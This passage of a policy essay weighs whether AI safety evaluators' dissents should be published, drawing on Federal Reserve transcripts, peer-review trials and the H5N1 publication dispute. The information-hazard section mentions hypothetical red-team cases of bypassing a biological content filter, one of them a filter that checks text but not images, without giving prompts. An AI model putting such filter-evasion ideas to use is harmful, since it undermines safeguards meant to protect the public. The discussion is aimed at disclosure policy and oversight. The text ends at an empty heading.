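| Numbers quoted, review of the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers quoted, policy debate | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements, policy debate | −16% | −34% |
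| Questions asked, policy debate | −29% | −52% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting, policy debate | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

Meetings became more scripted. In the policy debate, members used about 30% more words but took fewer turns. Newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the review of the economy, which suggests they had prepared harder. But in the policy debate, they asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics.

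The evidence on dissent itself is weaker than the rest. Hansen and colleagues used a computer to predict dissents in the policy debate from the topics members discussed, with Meade's coding as a guide, rather than counting them. The 3.5% effect is only about three percentage points, and it stopped being statistically significant when they used 70 topics instead of 40. When they used the dissents that Meade and Stasavage had recorded from the transcripts, newcomers again seemed to dissent less after 1993, but the difference was not significant.

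The fall in questions and statements may also be exaggerated, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed some short interjections. But editors had no obvious reason to cut more from newcomers than from veterans. Repeating the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 showed almost no differences of this kind between the two groups, so newcomers do not seem to have been changing their behaviour before the actual change.

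Hansen and colleagues weighed better preparation against conformity by measuring members' influence, using a method similar to the one that ranks web pages by the links they receive. Members scored highly if influential colleagues later took up their topics. After 1993, newcomers became more influential relative to veterans. Their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They judged that the benefit of preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity and that the net effect appeared positive, but they did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

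This is good evidence that publication can make reviewers work harder, but weaker evidence that it preserves dissent. A newcomer who raises a useful fact about unemployment can influence the next meeting without telling the chairman that he is wrong. That might be enough for a company that wants a better-informed discussion, but it might not be enough for one that needs someone to tell it to stop a release.

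### Did the argument move elsewhere?

Swank and colleagues argue that publication pushes the real debate into informal meetings beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit governors individually before a committee meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. Later, Greenspan shared his views with them at a board meeting the day before the committee met, without the regional presidents. Meyer found the discussion there much more open than at the transcribed committee meeting.

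This fits the steep fall in governors' voiced dissents, since governors could argue with Greenspan in private. But Meyer joined after the change, so his account cannot show that publication started the practice. Hansen and colleagues found that their main results were stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan. Private conversations between Greenspan and the governors therefore don't explain why the regional presidents changed how they spoke.

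AI reviewers could likewise move their arguments out of the written record. If a developer asks to hear objections by telephone before anything is in writing, the published review may show little disagreement even though there was a lot. METR publishes the original review alongside the updated one, which partly guards against this, but only for objections included in the original.

Hansen and colleagues describe how members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank compromised by committing to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Publishing prepared statements should do little to discourage debate, because members have already done their thinking by then. A written dissent is much more like one of these statements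 than like a remark made during debate, which courts also keep private.

### Publishing referees' reports

In journal peer review, an editor asks outside experts, called referees, whether to publish a paper, but can overrule them. "Open peer review" can mean publishing the referees' reports or revealing their names. *The present and future of peer review* treats these as distinct practices, and a journal can do either without the other.

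Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied five journals from the publisher Elsevier that began publishing referees' reports alongside accepted papers. The journals told referees about this when inviting them. Referees who agreed to review could not opt out of having their reports published, but could choose whether to be named. The data covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 completed reviews between 2010 and 2017.

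The share of invited referees who agreed to review fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it. This decline was part of a longer trend, and a similar decline occurred at five comparable journals that did not publish reports. After allowing for the trend, Bravo and colleagues found no significant effect on willingness to review. They also found no significant overall effect on what referees recommended, how long they took, or how positive their language was.

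The exception was referees who were neither professors nor holders of a doctorate, a group that probably included many younger people. They made more favourable recommendations during the pilot, and their odds of doing so rose by roughly 90% relative to the change among professors. Bravo and colleagues described the differences between groups as minor. People in this group also became more likely to accept an invitation, so the journals may have attracted more lenient reviewers without making anyone more lenient. But the result resembles the one at the Fed, where the newest members also reacted most.

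Only 8.1% of referees agreed to be named. Their recommendations were noticeably more positive than those of other referees, but they chose whether to be named after writing their reports, so referees who had written positive reports may have been more willing to sign them.

The journals published reports only on accepted papers, so a report recommending rejection would be published only if the editor overruled the referee. That referee's position is much like that of a reviewer who objects to a model that a company then releases. One respondent to the *Survey on open peer review* valued being able to see when an editor had accepted a paper despite a referee's advice to reject it. About three in five respondents thought publishing reports would improve peer review, and a fifth thought publishing them would make it worse.

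### Naming referees

The medical journal *BMJ* tested naming reviewers and publishing their reviews in two separate randomised trials. In the first, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) invited two reviewers for each of 125 papers. They asked one reviewer to let the paper's authors know their name, kept the other anonymous, and did not publish either review.

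Reviewers asked to be named declined to review more often than those who would stay anonymous (35% compared with 23%), a difference that was only just statistically significant. Two editors who did not know which reviewers had agreed to be named rated the quality of each review on a scale of 1 to 5. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, and both groups spent similar amounts of time on their reviews.

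By the second trial, *BMJ* reviewers already signed the reports they sent to authors. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, told a random half of the reviewers that the journal might also post their signed report on its website if it accepted the paper. Of the 1,039 people approached, 55% declined to take part. This figure is hard to interpret because they did not yet know which group they would be in, and the researchers had no normal refusal rate for comparison. None of those who agreed dropped out after learning their group.

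Telling reviewers that their reviews might be published had almost no effect on quality. The average score differed by 0.04 points, and the researchers considered 0.4 points the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. Reviewers who were told spent an average of 182 minutes on a review, compared with 157 minutes for the others. But everyone in the trial had accepted the possibility of publication, so people who would have written a blander review may already have declined.

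Neither trial rules out some softening of reviews. Named reviewers in the first trial recommended publication about 5 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points less often to 19 points more often. In the second, the difference was about 4 points, with an interval from 5 points less often to 13 points more often. Some loss of candour would also not show in the editors' scores, because a polite review can be detailed and well argued but leave out the reviewer's most damaging objection.

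Other research on naming reviewers is mixed. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, describes a randomised trial in which signed reviews were more courteous, and a study in which a journal's naming policy did not appreciably change how often reviewers hedged. In a survey of software engineers, most of the 12 reviewers and six authors said they were more likely to write "bland and cautious" reviews when they were not anonymous. Courtesy does not harm a safety review if the objection is still clear.

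### Text, names and delay

The studies changed different things, so they cannot show that publication in general does or does not reduce candour:

| Evidence | What changed | When outsiders could read it | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Discussion published word for word, with names | After five years | More preparation, fewer questions, some evidence of less dissent |
| Elsevier journals | Reports published, names optional | With the accepted paper | No significant overall effect on recommendations or tone |
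| *BMJ*, first trial | Authors learn the reviewer's name | Never | More refusals, similar quality |
| *BMJ*, second trial | Signed reports may be posted | With the accepted paper | Similar quality, 25 minutes more work |

Publishing the text of a finished report seems to do the least harm. In the large Elsevier study, only one group of referees showed any sign of greater leniency. Names appear to matter more, since more people refused to review when authors would learn their reviewers' names, and very few of the Elsevier referees chose to be named. Behaviour changed most at the Fed, but its transcripts exposed spontaneous discussion as well as names.

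There is less evidence on the effect of delay, because none of these studies compared delayed with immediate publication. Committee members at the Fed changed how they spoke even though the transcripts would not be published for five years. A delay that long makes a comment useless to traders, but many members would still have careers and reputations to protect when the transcripts came out. Delay may still have reduced the chilling effect without removing it.

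### Evaluators who need access

A journal referee has little to fear from an author, because the editor chooses who reviews future papers. An AI developer acts as both author and editor, since it writes the safety argument, decides whether to release the model despite objections, and chooses which outside evaluators to invite back.

Evaluators already face pressure from the developer, which reads even confidential reviews, so the effect of publication depends on how it changes that pressure. A public dissent embarrasses the developer more, but publication also lets other scientists see whether the evaluator missed an obvious flaw. An organisation known for rigorous work has a reputation to protect with both audiences, but a new one that hopes to be hired by several developers may worry mainly about pleasing them. The evidence from the Fed suggests that newcomers are the greater concern.

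The effect of publication on candour is easy to confuse with the effect of a developer's right to approve or edit a review. An evaluator that drops an objection before the company's lawyers read the draft might have kept it if it could publish freely. METR's disclosures of approval requirements let readers identify the reports it wrote under this pressure, but do not remove the pressure.

Refusals could also be a bigger problem for AI developers than they are for journals. When a *BMJ* reviewer declined, the editor could ask someone else on the list. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and losing even one could leave a developer without an expert on a particular risk. However, an evaluation organisation cannot hide its identity from the developer, so the *BMJ*'s result on naming applies better to individual members of its team.

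Publishing reviews could also leave the public better informed even if it deterred some reviewers from objecting. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviewers have a serious objection. If all reviews are confidential and everyone is frank, the developer reads 30 objections and the public reads none. If publication reduces the number by 44%, the entire fall in voiced dissents at the Fed, the developer and the public each read about 17. The public then knows more, but the developer knows less, and one of the 13 missing objections might have persuaded it to delay a release.

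A developer could try to recover the missing objections by letting reviewers send confidential comments as well. But if confidential comments are easy to send, reviewers may use them for objections they would otherwise have published, as the Fed's governors may have done with their private meetings.

### Employees

Employees risk more than outside evaluators because the developer pays their salaries and can end their careers there. Publication could increase this risk by drawing attention to them, or reduce it, since a company that dismisses a known critic may have to explain itself in public. Evidence from the Fed and the journals cannot show which effect is stronger, because Fed governors have terms of up to 14 years and journal referees usually have jobs elsewhere.

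There is little direct evidence from AI companies. The most suggestive case is Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, which shows why an employer should not be the only one to ask employees whether its model is dangerous.

Interviews by outsiders can help. Unnamed Anthropic employees gave METR conflicting explanations for the company's faster progress. So some employees will disagree with colleagues when speaking to an outsider, although disagreeing about the causes of progress is much less risky for them than calling a release reckless.

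The published account of an interview can also reveal who said what, even without names. If only three people work on a safeguard, the company can probably guess which of them criticised it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by interviewing several people from each team, choosing them without the company's help and combining their answers. Combining answers would lose some detail, however, and might hide an objection raised by a single well-informed person.

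People who have resigned can speak more freely, but they are not a random sample of the staff. Someone who left because managers ignored a warning has more reason to speak publicly than someone whose warning led to a fix. Some former employees still own shares or hope to work for another developer. Their accounts can show that a company handled a particular objection badly, but not how often employees keep objections to themselves.

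### How to test AI reviewers' candour

No published experiment appears to have compared what AI reviewers write for publication with what they write in confidence. Researchers could borrow the method of a journal trial, cited by van Rooyen and colleagues, in which 221 reviewers all commented on the same paper. Reviewers whose names would be shown to the authors were no better at finding the paper's errors than those who stayed anonymous.

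In an AI version, the organisers could give all reviewers the same invented safety case with several serious flaws planted in it. They would tell some reviewers that their reports would be confidential, others that the reports would be published anonymously, and others that they would be published with their names. They could then count how many flaws each group reported and how many reviewers recommended against release. A fourth group, told that their reports would be published after two years, would test the effect of delay, which neither the Fed nor the journals have isolated.

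Such an experiment would not capture evaluators' fear of losing access, because an invented developer can't refuse to invite them back. Real reviews could supply some of the missing evidence if evaluators recorded each objection and its severity before the developer saw a draft. An independent body could later compare these records with the published reviews. It would need to separate objections that the developer answered from those that the evaluator dropped or softened without a new reason.

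## The bird flu papers and the biosecurity board's split vote

Publishing a dissenting opinion might embarrass a Federal Reserve official or a journal referee. It could do wider harm when a reviewer objects to a model's biological or cyber capabilities, because the supporting evidence might help someone carry out an attack. A US government advisory board faced a similar problem in 2011 and 2012, when two laboratories wanted to publish research on bird flu.

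### Why scientists disputed publication

About 60% of people known to have caught the H5N1 strain of bird flu had died, according to the World Health Organization. Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths* that this figure is disputed because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. The virus rarely infected humans and hardly ever passed between them, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

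Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version of the bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The results gave governments warning that a pandemic strain might emerge in nature, so they could prepare for one. But the papers also explained how the researchers had altered the virus, and critics feared that terrorists or a hostile government would repeat the work.

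According to Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014), White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised the alarm. The health department then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no legal power over the papers (Epstein 2025), so its members were advisers, like the reviewers of an AI model.

On December 20, 2011, the government announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The members were unanimous. In a January 2012 article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

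The plan relied on the government giving the missing details to scientists who needed them, and *Science* would cooperate only if the process for doing so was set out in writing. In February 2012, the 22 invited participants at a WHO meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. They preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

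### The 12 to 6 vote

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met in private on March 29 and 30 to consider the new versions. Members also heard unpublished data on the virus's spread and a classified security briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

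The board printed both sides' reasons in the same document:

| Issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not, because the altered virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it appeared to be both |
| Would the data help public health? | They might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Perhaps, but not soon, and they might distract from more important natural changes in the virus |
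| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the data could damage it | It is essential, but publication would probably not bring the full benefits soon |

The main disagreement was about the properties of one virus, and the board explained it without including the mutations or the laboratory methods. Most readers could not tell who was right, but they could see which fact the two sides disputed, and a government that wanted a second opinion would have known what to ask.

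The vote itself is harder to interpret. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had effectively ruled out redaction beforehand, so members had to choose between full publication and none, even if they still preferred the December compromise. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had failed because there was no good international system for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on." The majority called for such a system in the report but did not list its absence as a reason for their vote. Some of the 12 may therefore have thought publication was the better of two bad options, which the vote count cannot show.

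### Osterholm's letter

The NSABB (2012) reported the vote in its first statement after the meeting but gave only the majority's reasons. For two weeks the public knew that six members had objected to publishing Fouchier's paper, but the board had not explained why.

On April 12 one of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, wrote to Amy Patterson, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) official to whom the board reported, and copied in his colleagues. He did not make the letter public, but an anonymous source leaked it to *Nature*, and the news staff of *Science* published it the next day. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives a detailed account, though Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News.

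Osterholm wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred," although he did not allege a sinister motive. He thought the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work had a stake in the decision because they did similar research. He also complained that nobody who did front-line H5N1 surveillance had spoken, and he called the security briefing useless.

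Patterson rejected the charges in a letter of April 25, which became public in May. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and not commented on it, that surveillance experts had attended, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She also wrote that NIH had received no suggestions from him about whom to invite, whereas he wrote that he had tried to get other flu researchers a hearing, and it is not clear from the two letters who was right.

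The board released its full report, including the minority's reasons, on the weekend after the leak, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). The leak may have hastened the release, but members were already working on the report. Extracts in *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) show that Osterholm had seen a draft dated April 11.

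The leaked letter was also less careful than the report, because in it Osterholm mentioned an unpublished result that Fouchier had described in the closed meeting. The board apparently meant the same result when it advised, without describing it, that certain additional information be kept out of the paper. Osterholm was writing for colleagues who already knew about the result, so he had no reason to remove it. An official dissent, edited for the public, would have been safer.

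Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later blamed secrecy for leaks and misunderstandings that damaged the board's credibility. Members could not correct false reports without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with an independent commission that would set its own agenda and limit the role of any agency that had funded the research under review. NIH had funded both bird flu studies and organised the March meeting.

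Apart from the unpublished result and a technical passage about repeating the experiments, most of Osterholm's complaints were about who spoke and what they left out. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI model who objects to how the developer chose the evidence or the reviewers can usually say so publicly without creating a hazard.

### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or from proof that something is possible, because a capable person may work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a promising way to do harm, even if the facts are already public.

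In December 2011, the biosecurity board tried to remove the data hazard from the bird flu papers. It accepted some idea hazard because it wanted the world to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The dispute then attracted months of publicity. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire this way, because an adversary may conclude that the secret is valuable.

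A dissent about an AI model can contain all three hazards. Suppose a reviewer gets past a biological filter in nine of sixty attempts, as in the invented case used earlier. The nine prompts are a data hazard, and a description of the trick they share is an idea hazard. The success rate alone mainly draws attention to the filter, which is the third hazard.

Suppose an attacker can think of 200 tricks, only one of which works, and needs a day to test each. Finding the one that works by testing them in random order would take about 100 days on average. If the dissent narrows the list to ten, the average falls to between five and six days. If it reveals only that someone has beaten the filter, the search still takes about 100 days, although the attacker may be more willing to start. This effect is probably small for a widely used model, because people who want to misuse it are likely to assume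 its filters have weaknesses.

The same approach works for an objection about capability. A reviewer could write that a model gives better help with laboratory work than the developer claims, and that the developer's test missed this because it was too easy. The reviewer could do so without printing the questions or the model's answers. In cybersecurity, a reviewer could report how many serious software flaws the model found but leave out the programs' names and the code that exploits the flaws.

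### When the problem itself is the hazard

Sometimes a reviewer's reason for objecting also reveals how to carry out an attack. Suppose a reviewer thinks a release should wait because the developer's filter checks text but not images. Anyone who reads that reason knows how to get past the filter. Naming a program in which a model has found a flaw reveals less, but it still shows attackers where to look.

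In 2005, the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The whole study was about a weakness, so removing a few figures would not have hidden it. The journal published the study, arguing that people should know about the danger and that open research makes the public safer in the end, as Holtcamp recounts.

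That argument is strongest when the people who learn of a weakness can do something about it. Dairies can change how they handle milk, whereas the users of an AI model cannot repair its filter. In the image example, the reviewer could publish the verdict immediately ("The release should wait until the developer closes a serious gap in its safeguards") and withhold the reason until the developer has done so. Attackers would then know that a gap exists, but not where to find it.

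Bostrom also cautions that secrecy has often served special interests, and that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to ignore it. Calling a reviewer's objection hazardous lets a developer avoid embarrassment as well as danger, so someone other than the developer should check the claim.

### Withholding, delay and restricted circulation

Withholding the methods works only if readers cannot easily reconstruct them. Some participants at the WHO meeting thought that knowledgeable scientists could have filled the gaps in the bird flu papers because the techniques were not new. A dissenting reviewer therefore has to consider what a skilled attacker could infer from the remaining text. Redaction can also remove too much. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one section only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers of that page cannot tell what the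 section is about.

Delay helps if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. The journals held back the bird flu papers while governments and scientists debated what to do, and flu researchers paused the most contentious experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. This allowed time for a safety review, but nobody could make people immune to the virus in that time. A software company, however, can often fix a flaw or retrain a filter within weeks and then let the reviewer publish the details. A deadline is still necessary, or a developer could keep an objection secret by never finishing the repair. Delay helps little once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

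The remaining option is to give the full details only to cleared readers. The WHO participants asked who would qualify, which organisation would decide, and how anyone could keep the information confidential once laboratories in many countries had it, but they had no quick answers. In its March report, the board again urged the US government to create such a system, and the six dissenters agreed.

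However, those same 22 participants had read the full and redacted papers under strict security, so it was feasible to show the details to a few people who had to judge them. The difficulty was getting the details to every laboratory that might use them to track the virus. A dissent about an AI model mainly has to reach people who can judge it, such as the developer's board and a government testing institute, so restricted circulation should be much easier than it was for the bird flu papers.

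*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) turns this idea into a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. Another criterion is whether the developer describes any notable disagreements over what the results mean. The two provisions would work well together if the independent body also stated whether the missing details supported the objection.

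Developers did not fully meet the standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds room for improvement in all three.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a developer can disclose about a biological risk without giving all the evidence. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty," that the model did not meet the higher CB-2 threshold, because it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

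*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, is close to a concurrence, because it accepts that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the basis for that conclusion. The decision depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of biological design, the human participants may have had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. These criticisms concern the number of experts and the design of the test, so none of them would help anyone make a weapon.

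The assessment also refers to non-public data behind Anthropic's decision but does not give the company's reason for keeping it private. The reason might be safety, or the concern about helping rivals that led to the November redactions. Anthropic had let outside groups examine the model for other risks but disclosed no such review of its chemical and biological capabilities. The assessment recommends letting a third party see all the data, ask questions and publish its conclusions. If that third party had disagreed about CB-2, it could have published its verdict and criticisms of the tests while showing the sensitive results only to a government institute.

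## How the cases differ and what a publication rule must decide

A reviewer can publish a verdict and show the sensitive results only to a government institute. These two arrangements are separate in most of the earlier cases. The table compares the earlier cases by what outsiders learn, when they learn it and who controls the text.

| Case | What the public gets | When | Who may redact | Does anyone disclose removals? | Reply | Who sees the full text |
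|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reports on OpenAI models | Verdict, reasons, some evidence | Around release | OpenAI | Yes, METR | OpenAI's own system card | METR and OpenAI |
| Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 | Verdict, reasons, examples | At release | Anthropic | Not stated | In the same document | Apollo and Anthropic |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Verdict, reasons, some evidence | Five weeks or more after deployment | Anthropic | Yes, METR | Mostly through revisions to the report | METR and Anthropic |
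| METR's November study | Verdict, little of the key evidence, no minority view | A week after the study ended | Anthropic | Yes, METR | Separately, online and in letters | METR and Anthropic |
| US Supreme Court | Votes, names, reasons | With the decision | Does not arise | Does not arise | Majority can answer the dissent | Everyone |
| EU Court of Justice | One judgment, no votes | With the decision | The judges | No | None | The judges |
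| FDA advisory committee | Votes, names, reasons, most evidence | Before the decision | FDA | Yes, for closed sessions | Company argues its case at the meeting | FDA |
| Federal Reserve transcripts | Whole discussion, with names | After five years | The Fed | In general terms | Within the discussion | The Fed |
| Elsevier journals | Reports on accepted papers, names optional | With the paper | The journal | Not reported | Authors revise the paper | Editors and authors |
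| Bird flu board | Vote count, both sides' reasons, no methods | Two weeks after the vote, before the papers appeared | The board and officials | Partly | Both sides in one document | The board and officials |

In all four AI cases, the company under review controls the redactions. The Fed also edits the record of its own decisions, but the FDA and the bird flu board removed material from documents about other people's work. The AI cases tend to come late, whereas an FDA committee votes while the agency can still change its decision.

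### What triggers publication

A rule that covered only dissents would have missed the May review in which METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it. It would also give developers a reason to persuade a reviewer to change a dissent to a concurrence.

The duty could instead begin when a developer commissions a review, whatever the reviewer concludes. The developer would announce the review at the start, so the public would notice if the review never appeared. Such an announcement would have exposed any silent withdrawal from METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

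### Before or after release

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a system for reporting safety information to governments. They ask whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches some threshold of capability or risk. They note that a threshold may be harder to define. A threshold would also be a poor deadline for dissents, because reviewers may disagree about whether the model has reached it.

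Requiring publication before release gives an objection its best chance of changing the decision, but leaves less time for testing. If a reviewer has 20 business days and the developer needs the last five to check the report for secrets, 15 remain for testing. A rule could leave more time for testing by requiring only the verdict and main reasons before release, and the full report some weeks later.

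### Named or anonymous authors

The journal trials suggest that naming individuals has more drawbacks than publishing their text, which is a reason to name the evaluation organisation and let its staff choose whether to be named. In a small field, however, anonymous reviewers may still be identifiable. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers might identify the developer behind an anonymous report from the evaluations it describes, and they could identify a specialist reviewer in the same way.

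The organisation should still record who wrote each opinion. Otherwise nobody could check later whether an anonymous reviewer, in the dissent or the majority, had a conflict of interest.

### Who settles a disputed redaction

The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 were much narrower than the right it held over METR's November study. As Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. Readers can therefore learn that the two sides disagree, but Anthropic still makes the final decision on redactions.

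*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stronger check for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Authors who wanted to withhold evidence from the public would show it to a confidential panel, which could rule that it was not sensitive enough to withhold. The conference can enforce such a ruling by rejecting the paper. For a deployment decision, a regulator or an arbitrator named in the evaluator's contract would have to do the same job, with a deadline so that the dispute ended while the public was still interested in the model.

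A rule that covers only redactions would miss evidence that the developer never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* left this gap open. Reviewers could instead list all the important nonpublic evidence they saw, whether the developer redacted it or never included it.

### A right of reply

In its four-company pilot, METR sent each company a draft one week before publication, for notice rather than approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information the companies supplied. This procedure lets developers correct mistakes without giving them a say over the conclusions.

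The developer's reply should appear next to the objection. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish used the social network X to respond to the November study, so people who read only the study would have missed his view that AI's exact effect was hard to measure. Reviewers also need one chance to answer any new argument. The FDA's advisers did not get that chance before the agency approved aducanumab.

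### Preventing misreadings

A separate correction such as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* will not reach most people who see an evaluator's name in a system card. A rule could have the reviewer choose one of four labels ("agrees", "agrees for different reasons", "disagrees" or "gives no opinion") and require the developer to print it wherever it cites the review. METR's statement on o1-preview would have carried the last label, which is hard to mistake for approval.

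Dissents need a different safeguard, because a reviewer can object to a safety claim without believing the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer calls it "very unlikely" that a model can help build a weapon, and a reviewer puts the chance at 20%. The reviewer disagrees but still thinks the model probably can't help build one. Reviewers should therefore state which claim they dispute, how likely they think the danger is and whether they would delay the release.

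Vishwarupe and colleagues would also restrict what developers may claim. If authors cannot show their evidence to anyone, even in confidence, they may mention a result as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Reviewers make mistakes, and others can find them only if they can see the evidence. Cotra's argument that readers should not have to trust evaluators on unsettled scientific questions applies to dissents as much as to reassuring reviews. If a reviewer publishes only "the release should wait", the developer can dismiss the objection as uninformed, alarmed readers can exaggerate it, and outsiders cannot show that either is wrong.

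Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce, which they call an "evidential inversion". They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. To check a disputed result, outsiders need the test questions, the scoring rules and the exact model version. Publishing these alongside a dissent would let them test both the developer's claim and the reviewer's objection.

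Supporters of this position can accept exceptions for dangerous details, but they reject secrecy as the default and would require anyone who wants to withhold a passage to justify doing so.

### The case for publishing the judgement and describing the gaps

The best argument for Anthropic's arrangement, in which outsiders see private material and publish their conclusions, is that developers would probably show reviewers much less if they had to publish whatever they showed. Reviewers would then have to rely on tests they could run themselves. METR uncovered two of Anthropic's mistakes by asking questions in private.

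A good description of the gaps also helps readers who have more authority than the general public. Byrne (2026) could ask Anthropic for the redacted evidence on behalf of a House of Commons committee because METR had disclosed that the evidence existed.

The public then depends on the reviewer to describe the gaps frankly. In the four-company pilot, METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly to keep good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but readers cannot judge how weak these were.

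### The case for telling only the government

A government can act on a dissent in ways the public can't. In the system Kolt and colleagues propose, officials who receive a worrying report could ask the developer for more information, consult specialists in national security or public health, and request or run further tests. They could also read the exact prompts that defeat a filter, which no responsible reviewer would publish while the filter was still in use. The dissent also wouldn't affect the developer's share price unless someone leaked it.

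Kolt and colleagues propose that only government receive details of how a company trains and deploys its models. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to selected independent experts and to other developers that file reports of their own. This second category includes the results of external evaluations and accounts of review procedures that failed or that the company did not adopt. Other developers might therefore read about an overruled objection, but not about the model's architecture or training data. For reports that could damage a company's reputation, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing its name from the copies that experts and other developers receive, but not from the government's.

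Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to be independent and to have the security to protect the information, the technical skill to understand it, and the resources and legal power to act on it. They expect governments to need a lot of time and talent to develop this combination. Byrne's committee is independent of the developers but would need technical help and cannot itself order a company to delay a model. The UK AI Security Institute has the specialists, but White (2026), writing for Anthropic, calls the Institute's work with the company a "partnership". A single body may not be enough, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields.

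Developers may be reluctant to report information that exposes them to lawsuits, and a duty to disclose test results could lead some to test less rigorously. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability arising from taking part, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. In a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

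The proposal needs one major change to work for dissents, because it relies on developers to write the reports. A company should not be the only source for an objection to its own decision, so the reviewer should file it directly. The government also needs a legal right to the material, so that a developer cannot refuse a request for it the way Anthropic refused Byrne's committee.

Сизов reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison arguably supports confidential reporting better than it supports Anthropic's own arrangement. Bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, but they work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

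The main danger of reporting objections only to the government is that officials may ignore a sound one without anyone else knowing. Publishing a yearly count of unresolved objections would show that they exist, but not whether officials handled them well.

### The facts in dispute

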